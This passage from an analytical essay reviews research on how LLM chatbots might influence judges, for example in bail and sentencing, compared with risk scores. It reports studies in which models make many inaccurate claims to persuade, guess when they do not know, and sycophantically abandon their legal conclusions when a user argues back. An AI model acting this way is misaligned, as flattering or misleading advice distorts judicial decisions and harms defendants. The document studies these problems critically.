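The limit also cut the number of factual claims the LLM made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive they were. This is only a correlation, and shortening a message removes other things besides claims. But it fits the 2025 experiments, in which models told to use facts were the most persuasive.

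The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a different model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason the claims persuade.

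Judges are better able than survey participants to check legal claims and have more reason to. But the median conversation in the first of the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and a judge with only a few minutes to decide whether to release someone could not look up 37 claims.

### Choosing which facts to mention

An LLM can also influence a judge without making an explicit argument. For example, if a judge asks for a summary of a police report, the summary might mention the defendant's missed court date but not the hospital stay that caused it. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but the judge would see a reason to set bail and wouldn't know to question it.

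No experiment seems to have tested slanted summaries on judges. Nielsen and colleagues tested ordinary AI summaries and highlighting on 206 law students, who had to find information in legal complaints and assess their quality. The one-sentence summaries had no measurable effect on performance. Highlighting made the students about 30% faster without lowering the quality of their work, which suggests they let the software direct their attention to the relevant passages. We don't know what they would have missed if the software had highlighted the wrong passages.

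There is more evidence about writing assistants that suggest one-sided text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favor one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

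Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found a similar shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that most participants didn't notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did. The researchers explain that people who accept the suggestions are in effect writing the biased view themselves.

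This is the closest laboratory evidence to a judge drafting an order with a chatbot. Writing down reasons might help a judge find weak points in an argument, but if an LLM suggests the sentences, writing could instead make the judge more committed to the LLM's argument.

The draft may also misrepresent the judge to its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. As the title indicates, the help distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. A similar distortion in a ruling could mislead the parties and an appeals court about what the judge thought, even if the judge's view never changed.

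### Sounding confident

A judge who knows how often people with a given risk score miss court can tell from the score how uncertain the outcome is. An LLM's prose may not convey that uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how people judge an answer's reliability from its wording. Its 301 participants saw questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

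The researchers varied how certain the model's answers sounded and how long its explanations were. People were more confident in answers that began with "I am sure" than in those that began with "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

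Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, as researchers do for risk scores. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers with a statement of confidence, both close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers were much more informative, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, but ordinary explanations didn't convey this information to the reader.

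In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer the questions, and they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. The researchers had selected many hard questions, and the models answered only about half of the set correctly. Participants would have chosen some of the same answers without the LLM, but people without specialist knowledge score only about 35% on similar questions, so the LLM probably influenced many of the answers. Participants had little other information to rely on, and a judge reading about a familiar statute would have more.

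Newer models know much more than the ones in that study, but many still give wrong answers when they could admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including law, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right.

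In the firm's October and November 2026 results, this rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among leading models. Suppose a judge asks 100 questions and the model doesn't know the answer to 20 of them. The judge would get about 12 wrong answers to those 20 questions at a rate of 59%, and about one at 4%. The rates combine all the fields, so the rates for legal questions may differ, and they don't measure how sure the wrong answers sound. But they show that the choice of chatbot can greatly affect how much false advice a judge receives.

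### Answering objections

A chatbot can reply to a judge's particular objection, which a risk score can't. The reply could make the decision better if the objection was mistaken, or worse if the judge was right and gave in.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4 on topics such as school uniforms. Each side made an opening argument, answered the other's, and then responded to the rebuttal. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

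When GPT-4 had these personal facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people, with a confidence interval of 26% to 161%. Without them, the odds were 22% higher, but this could easily be due to chance. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold for significance.

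In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points. So there is little reason so far to think that knowing a judge's background would make a chatbot much more persuasive.

These debates are weak evidence about whether answering objections makes advice more persuasive, because every debate had a rebuttal stage. To measure the effect of the replies, the researchers needed a group that read GPT-4's opening argument but got no response to their own. The comparison between a message and a conversation comes closer, but the conversation also contained more text. It is therefore plausible that answering objections helps persuade people, but there is little direct evidence for it.

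### Jurors who hear from a judge and an AI

People might still discount advice because it comes from a machine. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested this in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide verdicts and sentences. They recruited 1,735 and 1,731 people for two online experiments, and analyzed the 787 and 860 who passed all the attention checks.

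Participants read about a murder and learned that an experienced judge and an AI disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison or receive a suspended sentence. They then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference to their choices, but the facts of the case did. In the first experiment, the average was 3.4 when the defendant had killed a husband who regularly beat her, and 5.2 when she had killed a chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him.

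Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. But the judge and the AI always disagreed, and every group received advice, so the results would look the same if participants had ignored both. The experiments therefore measured whether people preferred one adviser to the other, not how much either influenced them.

The AI also gave only a recommendation, with no reasons and no chance to ask questions, so in that respect it was more like a risk tool's grid than a chatbot. The findings are evidence against a strong aversion to machines among Japanese laypeople, at least in these two cases, but they don't show how jurors would respond to an AI that argued for its recommendation.

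### Would trained judges respond the same way?

Nearly all the evidence on persuasion comes from laypeople, mostly talking about politics. A judge deciding whether to release someone has legal training, a file of facts and a duty to apply the law, so they might reasonably object that we can learn little about this work from an opinion survey.

The chatbot's instructions are different too. Hackenburg and colleagues told the LLMs in their experiments to persuade people, but a judge's chatbot is normally told to help, and may simply agree with whatever view the judge expresses. An ordinary chatbot may well therefore have a smaller effect than the LLMs in the experiments.

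Legal training probably offers some protection, but the anchoring studies are a reason not to rely on it. The judges in Englich's research had the relevant expertise and were still swayed by a number they knew was meaningless. The 2026 experiments also hint that knowledge reduces LLMs' lead over human persuaders without removing it. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. However, knowing more about a policy debate is not the same as having years of experience as a judge.

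A better reason to expect judges to resist persuasion is that they hear from both sides. Imhoff and Nickolaus found that the defense's demand, like the prosecution's, pulled sentences toward it, so an opposing number can offset the first one, at least on average. Lawyers can also counter arguments, but not those a chatbot makes to the judge in an exchange they never see. The judge can ask the chatbot to argue the other side, but has to think of doing so.

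Unlike survey participants, judges must also often give reasons for their rulings. This requirement should help when the judge works out the reasons independently, but it helps much less when the chatbot supplies them, because the judge can copy a persuasive answer straight into the order.

The effects of these conversations fade, but that offers little protection in court. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the LLMs' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A voter persuaded by a conversation may change her mind back before the election, but a judge may sign an order the same afternoon. A defendant jailed because of that order stays in jail even if the judge later forgets the argument.

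I think these points make it likely that a conversation would move judges more than a bare score when they have no firm view of the case. We can't combine the published numbers to estimate how much more, because they are in different units. The anchoring effect of 0.58 is in standard deviations, the persuasion effects are in points on an opinion scale, and the Dane County trial measured changes in the share of decisions that matched the recommendation.

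### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have randomly assigned judges to receive either a score or a conversation. The trials in Dane County and Utah compared judges' decisions with and without a score. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues compared judges with and without a chatbot and varied their training, but no group had a risk score. Even among laypeople, the closest comparison is between a written message and a conversation.

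A useful experiment would change only the form of the advice. One group of judges might see that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. A second would see the same forecast with a written explanation, and a third could also question a chatbot about it. Comparing decisions in the first two groups would measure the effect of the explanation, and comparing the second and third would measure what the conversation adds.

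The researchers would also need to make some of the forecasts wrong, using invented cases so that no real defendant suffered. Otherwise, they would learn which form of advice persuades judges most, but not whether judges who can ask questions are better at noticing bad advice.

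## Whose view does a chatbot give, its own or the judge's?

A chatbot can give its own view or the judge's, depending on the model and on how the judge asks. When models read both sides' full briefs, the best of them applied the law as written more consistently than federal judges did. But when a user argued back, some recent models dropped their first answer more than half the time.

If a judge's question to a chatbot reveals the judge's opinion, the answer can repeat that opinion, whereas a risk score can't change in this way.

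### Precedent or sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. In the case, a senior officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes.

The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Each judge received an earlier decision on the legal point, which supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal, a difference the designers considered legally irrelevant.

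GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. In that situation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant and showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, much like 91 law students who had decided the same case.

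None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a judge moved by a defendant's remorse might not notice its effect on their decision. GPT-4o's advice would tend to counter that effect.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success. When they told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who looks beyond formal rules to policy and morality, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and gave policy reasons. Its decisions varied with sympathy only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. By their account, it then approved the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often, the opposite of what the judges did.

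They also tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. But Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of its two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one of its settings.

GPT-4o received the cues about sympathy word for word, in the facts and briefs. Posner and Saran suggest that it missed them because it had to work from summaries, but by their own description, the summaries replaced only the trial judgment and the precedent. It seems more likely that models differ in how they respond to sympathy.

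### Which state's law applies?

War crimes appeals are rare, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with a car accident. A passenger is badly hurt and sues the driver, her friend. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the experiment was designed. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

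In half the versions, the case is in a Wyoming court, which follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in a South Dakota court, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both people lived. They had given the case to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it.

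| Who decided | Followed the law, as the designers defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Neither the judges nor any of the models significantly favored the more sympathetic party. The judges do seem to have disliked Kansas's cap. Kansas law was the correct choice for 46% of them, but only 31% applied it.

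The comparison between 100% and 52% exaggerates the judges' mistakes. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because a court may also weigh other ties to a state. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there. That may be a reasonable use of the discretion the standard gives.

Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, which makes it a fairer test. On average across the four versions set in each state, judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. (The groups differed in size, so these figures don't average to 52%.) Both figures are rough because each version had only seven or eight judges, but GPT-5's lead looks much smaller where the law is clearest.

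In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o is better than professional judges. They argue that if it were, law students would be too, since GPT-4o and the students decide alike. But this doesn't follow, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's remorse in an appeal and worse at nearly everything else the job requires.

For a judge seeking advice, the conditions of these experiments matter as much as the scores. GPT-5 received the facts, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every source cited in the memoranda. A judge who types a short question gives a chatbot much less information and chooses what to leave out.

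### Details that shouldn't matter

Irrelevant factors other than sympathy could also sway a model. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) audits 16 models using JudiFair, a dataset of 177,100 sets of case facts covering 65 characteristics, which can take 161 values in total. The models showed stronger bias on demographic characteristics than on others. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer, and a model's country of origin made no significant difference.

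This doesn't contradict Posner and Saran's results. They ran each version of one case 25 times, so they could detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one. An audit as large as JudiFair can detect small biases, so a statistically significant bias may not be large. A small bias could still matter in a court system that handles millions of cases.

The order of the evidence can also change a model's answer. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, as Polish judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and laypeople had done in an earlier experiment. These are the average ratings when they were asked only once, after reading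 everything:

| Who rated | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

The newer model was therefore steadier than the people. But the differences grew to 1.77 for people, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-5.2 when the researchers also asked for a rating halfway through. A judge might similarly describe the defense's evidence to a chatbot, ask for a first impression, and then add the prosecution's evidence.

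Bessis and colleagues tried telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. None of these instructions reliably removed the effect of order, though telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points.

### Sentences that vary less

When every judge gives a model the same facts in the same words, its answers tend to vary less than the judges' own. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences differed from each other significantly less than the judges' did.

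The models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers treat this average as a conservative benchmark. They conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

The finding about consistency is more convincing than the one about accuracy, because any answer near the middle scores well on this benchmark. Suppose judges' sentences for the same crime are spread evenly from three to nine years. The average is six, and the typical judge is a year and a half from it. A model that always answers seven years is one year from it, so the model would count as more accurate than the typical judge, even if six is the right sentence and the model is too harsh every time.

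### One adviser for many judges

Suppose 100 of these judges each sentence one defendant after consulting the model, and each moves 40% of the way towards its answer (a weight of advice of 0.4). The judge who would have given 3 years now gives 4.6, and the one who would have given 9 gives 8.2. The range shrinks from 6 years to 3.6, which a court would probably welcome. But the average sentence rises from 6 years to 6.4, which adds a total of 40 years in prison across the 100 defendants.

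Before the judges had the model, their errors partly offset each other across the court, although this didn't help the defendant who got nine years. The model's error pushes every sentence in the same direction, so the judges' errors become what statisticians call correlated, meaning they tend to occur together.

In the car accident case, for example, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong state's law in every run under the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have treated the law of the parties' home state as always applicable. Most judges working alone chose the right law. If they had all relied on GPT-4.1, they would all have made the same mistake, and discussing the case with colleagues would only have made them more confident.

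Correlated errors also weaken the protection that appeals provide. Suppose three appeals judges each have a 10% chance of getting a legal question wrong, independently of each other. The chance that at least two are wrong, and so the court is wrong, is 2.8%. If all three take the answer from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the court has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Risk scores also have correlated errors, because the PSA gives every judge the same points for a missed court date. But the points are public, and researchers can check the scores against what defendants later did. An LLM's mistake about one statute may go unnoticed until someone asks about that statute and checks the answer.

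A shared error still has one advantage, since the developer may be able to correct it for every court at once. Using several chatbots should also help, but only if they don't make the same mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may well make them.

### How training can reward agreement

When many judges use the same model, it can lead them to the same wrong answer, but it can also give each judge the answer they already favor. This tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view is called sycophancy, and it probably comes largely from how developers make LLMs helpful.

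An LLM first learns to predict text. Developers then usually ask people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the LLM so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, this training rewards the LLM for agreeing as well as for being right.

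Training can make a chatbot agree with its users even if nobody intends it to. A rater who is wrong may choose an answer that says "you're right" as readily as a rater who is right, and the training process can't always separate the two cases.

### When the user argues back

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how often models change their answers about legal cases. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeals judges had disagreed, so either side could plausibly win.

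Each model first decided a case from the facts and the main legal question. The researchers then gave it an argument for the opposite result in two different ways. In one, the model saw the facts and the argument but not its own earlier decision. In the other, the argument came in a conversation, as the user's reply to that decision. These are the results for some of the models, each at the higher of its two reasoning settings:

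| Model | Changed its decision: argument alone | Changed its decision: argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |

GPT-5.1 supplied the arguments in both methods, so argument quality can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often in conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy caused by training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek changed their decisions less often when they could see their first answer, which suggests that seeing it anchored them.

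Sycophancy therefore varies a lot between models, and some hardly showed it in this test. The user always replied with a full legal argument, so we can't tell how the models would respond to a judge who only hinted at a preference or said "I don't agree".

### Are AI judges too easily persuaded?

In Suttle and Lillis's main test, a model acted as a judge hearing two opposing lawyers. Four LLMs played the lawyers and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then paired these arguments at random and had 20 models, or versions of models with different settings, decide who should win. In all, they ran 24,000 trials.

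Each LLM lawyer argued a randomly chosen side, so every lawyer would have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. The stronger lawyer won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judging model. When the judge was one of the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the figure was around 60% to 63%. Before one of the judging models, the strongest lawyer, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, more than 90% of the time.

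Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that an advocate's quality shouldn't affect the outcome this much, because that favors people who can afford the best lawyers. The concern is fair, but these win rates don't show that the models were too persuadable. In a case that divides appeals judges, the better argument should win more often. Nobody gave the same arguments to human judges, so we don't know whether the models were easier to persuade than human judges would be.

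Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which arguments were more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest. The models may therefore have responded to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard of comparison.

The clearest evidence of a problem is that the order of the two sides' briefs can change which side a judging model picks, though no court would accept that order as a reason for its decision. When the researchers repeated the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order reversed, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the judging model.

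A version of the small model GPT-5-nano had the highest rate of reversals, although it had looked the least persuadable in the main test. It seems to have resisted the better arguments only because it couldn't reliably tell them from the worse ones.

Suttle and Lillis conclude from the test with two lawyers that showing a model arguments from both sides largely removes the problem of sycophancy, because there is no single user's opinion for it to agree with. A judge who consults a chatbot alone and describes the case in their own words doesn't get this benefit.

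### Judges who decide first

In Shenzhen, judges tell the LLM which result to defend. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Chinese court's systematic use of an LLM to generate judicial opinions, which they think may be the first in the world. They describe three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The LLM writes reasoning based on that decision.
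3. The judge revises the reasoning and issues the final judgment.

Liu and Li expect this pattern to remain typical even as AI improves, because judges will still be accountable for the result. Deciding before consulting the LLM protects judges from being anchored by its answer, but Liu and Li argue that the process may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes.

A judge who struggles to justify detaining someone may start to doubt that detention is right, but an LLM can remove that struggle. Liu said in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that judges can easily steer such a tool to produce whatever text they like, and may therefore examine their own thinking less. LLMs can easily argue either side of a case. Acting as lawyers for Suttle and Lillis, they wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of cases that had divided appeals judges.

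The judge then reads a fluent argument for a conclusion they have already reached. The third step is to improve the reasoning, so they may never reconsider the decision itself. A heavy caseload, such as the one Zheng reports for Shenzhen's judges, makes this more likely.

Reading the LLM's draft could also have the opposite effect, because the judge may reconsider if the best case for detention looks weak. Liu and Li tested their theory in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. The theory is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that LLM-written reasons make judges more biased.

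This kind of effect is also hard to detect with the usual measures. If the LLM defends the judge's first decision and the judge keeps it, agreement is perfect, the measured influence on the outcome is zero, and the weight of advice is undefined. But the judge may have become more confident and less willing to listen to a later objection. Researchers could test for this by measuring judges' confidence before and after they read the draft, then giving them new evidence against the decision.

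### The same bail facts, asked two ways

The invented 22-year-old from earlier has a pending charge, a past misdemeanor conviction and a missed court date. Suppose a letter in his file shows that he missed court because he was in the hospital. The PSA rates his risk of missing court at 4 and his risk of a new arrest at 5, whichever judge has the case.

One judge types all of this into a chatbot and asks, "Why should I detain him?" The question assumes that he should be detained. A chatbot that answers it directly might list the pending charge, the missed date and the score of 5. These points are all true, but the answer might not mention the hospital, or that about seven in ten defendants with this score in Multnomah County were not arrested again. A chatbot could give this answer without being sycophantic, since a law clerk asked the same question might write the same memo.

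Another judge types the same facts and asks, "What should I do?" This leaves the recommendation to the model, so its own tendencies affect the answer more. If it behaves as GPT-5 did in the car accident case, it may go straight to the legal test for detention, apply it strictly and recommend release with regular check-ins. Its answer could still depend on whether the judge mentioned the hospital letter first or last.

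Suppose the second judge isn't satisfied and argues for detention. A model that behaves as GPT-5.1 did in Suttle and Lillis's test will change its recommendation about one time in ten, while one that behaves as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did will change it more than half the time. The rates for bail questions could be quite different, since the test used difficult appeals and carefully written arguments. Even so, the two judges could easily end up with opposite advice about the same man.

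Some judges and scholars hope that LLMs will make judging more objective by reducing the role of judges' own choices. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. The bail example supports their skepticism, because the judge chooses what to ask and when to stop.

A judge may also mistake the chatbot's agreement for an independent second opinion. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that a statute allows detention on this charge. If an adviser agrees with the judge 80% of the time when the judge is right and 30% of the time when the judge is wrong, its agreement should raise the judge's confidence to 80%. If a sycophantic chatbot agrees 90% of the time when the judge is right and 80% when the judge is wrong, its agreement should raise it only to about 63%. The judge sees the same "yes" in both cases and usually has no way to know how much more confident it should make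 them.

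## What do risk scores predict about chatbots in court?

Experience with risk scores suggests that judges will differ widely in how they use chatbots, and that the average effect on who goes to jail, and for how long, may be small. It is a much weaker guide to how chatbots will affect judges' reading of the law or the reasons they give, because risk scores don't include legal interpretations or written reasons.

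### The argument from scores to chatbots

Judges in Dane County and Utah received advice from a computer that they were free to reject, and their agreement with it rose by only about six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the declining influence of Virginia's risk scores should calm fears of automation bias, though they leave LLMs to future research. A reader could easily extend that reassurance to chatbots and conclude that they will change few rulings, because judges are free to reject a chatbot's advice too.

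The conclusion follows only if chatbots share the features that kept the influence of scores small. They share some of them.

### What probably carries over

Judges differed a lot in how often they followed the same kind of risk tool, and there is no obvious reason chatbots would make them more alike. If anything, the differences should grow, because some judges will never open a chatbot. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast figures for a city, such as the number of grant applications. In ten rounds, participants could see a recommendation labeled as coming from a personal AI assistant only if they typed a code within a few seconds. Twenty never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never saw the advice, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it twice. If everyone had been equally likely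 to get it in each round, about 34 people would have seen it once, rather than 12.

It is less certain that the effects of chatbots will fade as those of risk scores did. Judges gradually returned to their old habits after courts introduced risk scores, and logins to Pakistan's JudgeGPT also fell sharply. But a risk score saves a judge little work, while a chatbot that drafts or summarizes can save hours, so judges have a reason to keep using it after training ends. Developers also keep replacing chatbots with better ones, whereas a tool like the PSA can stay the same for years.

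Albright's results from Kentucky and the election study by Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges also follow advice more when it protects them from blame. The same motive appears outside court. *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) reports an experiment in which experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for them.

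Whether a chatbot offers this protection depends on who knows the judge used it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate procedures for sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered human review of an algorithm's recommendation as fair as a decision by a human alone, even when the review was minimal, although the result was weaker among Black liberals. A judge who uses a court's official chatbot may therefore lose little public approval. But a judge who consults ChatGPT in private can't point to its advice without admitting to using it, and AI use can itself attract blame, as it did for the two federal judges who withdrew rulings in 2025.

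### What may not carry over

Courts that use risk scores provide one in every case, but judges choose when to ask a chatbot. If judges ask mainly when they are unsure, a chatbot could have a large effect in those cases but a small effect on average. Suppose a judge consults a chatbot in 30 close cases out of 100 and it changes the decision in 6 of them. The average effect, 6 in 100, would be similar to Dane County's, but the chatbot would have changed one in five of the decisions on which the judge sought help. Small obstacles also affect how often people get advice. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants obtained the AI's advice in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code to get it and 25% when the code had ten characters, partly because many failed to type the longer code in time.

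A chatbot's advice can also cover more than a risk score does. Albright places court systems on a spectrum. At one end, judges get no algorithmic information. Further along, they get a prediction, then a recommendation as well, and at the other end, rules dictate the result. A chatbot can move along most of this spectrum in one conversation, depending on what the judge asks. It can also explain what a statute means, which a risk score never does. A judge who accepts a wrong reading of a bail statute may apply that reading to every later defendant the statute covers.

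Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can also draft the order. Rejecting a score adds almost no work, because the judge has to write the order anyway, whereas rejecting a chatbot's draft means writing another one. Evidence that judges readily override scores is therefore weak evidence that they will readily discard a usable draft at the end of a long day.

A chatbot's draft can also make the judge's reasoning harder to see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that judges who claim to weigh many factors often rely on very few. In a bail experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple rule using two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A chatbot can easily write an order that discusses ten factors, even if the judge considered only two.

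Finally, a chatbot often gives no single recommendation to compare with the ruling. In Dane County, the grid produced one for every defendant, even when the judge didn't see it. A judge who asks a chatbot six questions may get no recommendation, or one in the second answer and a different one in the fifth. Researchers must decide which answer counts as the advice before they can count how often judges override it.

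### How much weight people give advice

To predict a chatbot's influence, we need to know roughly how far people usually move towards advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments with 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their initial judgement to the advice. The average was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice. The advice's actual accuracy didn't independently predict how much weight people gave it.

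These averages are probably too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and studies typically count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. Judges may also give advice less weight than most people do, because *Receiving other people's advice* reports that more knowledgeable participants discounted it more. On the other hand, judges may give advice more weight in sentencing, because a crime has no single correct sentence. When the adviser's description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer.

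*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on legal work. In late 2022, the researchers asked 1,019 lawyers, police officers, paralegals and others to forecast whether real defendants would commit another felony. Participants then saw a second forecast, attributed to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like them. They gave this advice less than half the weight in 79% of responses, and gave the algorithm slightly more weight than the judge. Participants' stated views of algorithms poorly predicted their behavior. For example, one participant changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, then wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors."

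Only 2.8% of that sample had been judges. Fewer than 5% of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled examined optional advice, and very few involved a live conversation, which may well be more persuasive than a number. A weight of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point for judges, but anything from 0.2 to 0.55 is plausible.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on judges. It has four quantities:

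- J is the judge's first view of the sentence.
- M is the chatbot's own view, which it would give if it didn't know the judge's.
- w is the weight the judge gives to the advice.
- s is the share of the judge's own view that the chatbot returns. At 0 the chatbot gives its own view, and at 1 it repeats the judge's.

The judge's final decision is then:

final sentence = J + w(1 − s)(M − J)

Suppose the judge first thinks of 24 months, the chatbot's unadjusted recommendation is 36, and w is 0.3. If s is 0, the chatbot recommends 36 months and the judge moves 30% of the way there, to 27.6. If s is 0.8, the chatbot recommends 26.4 months and the judge ends at 24.72.

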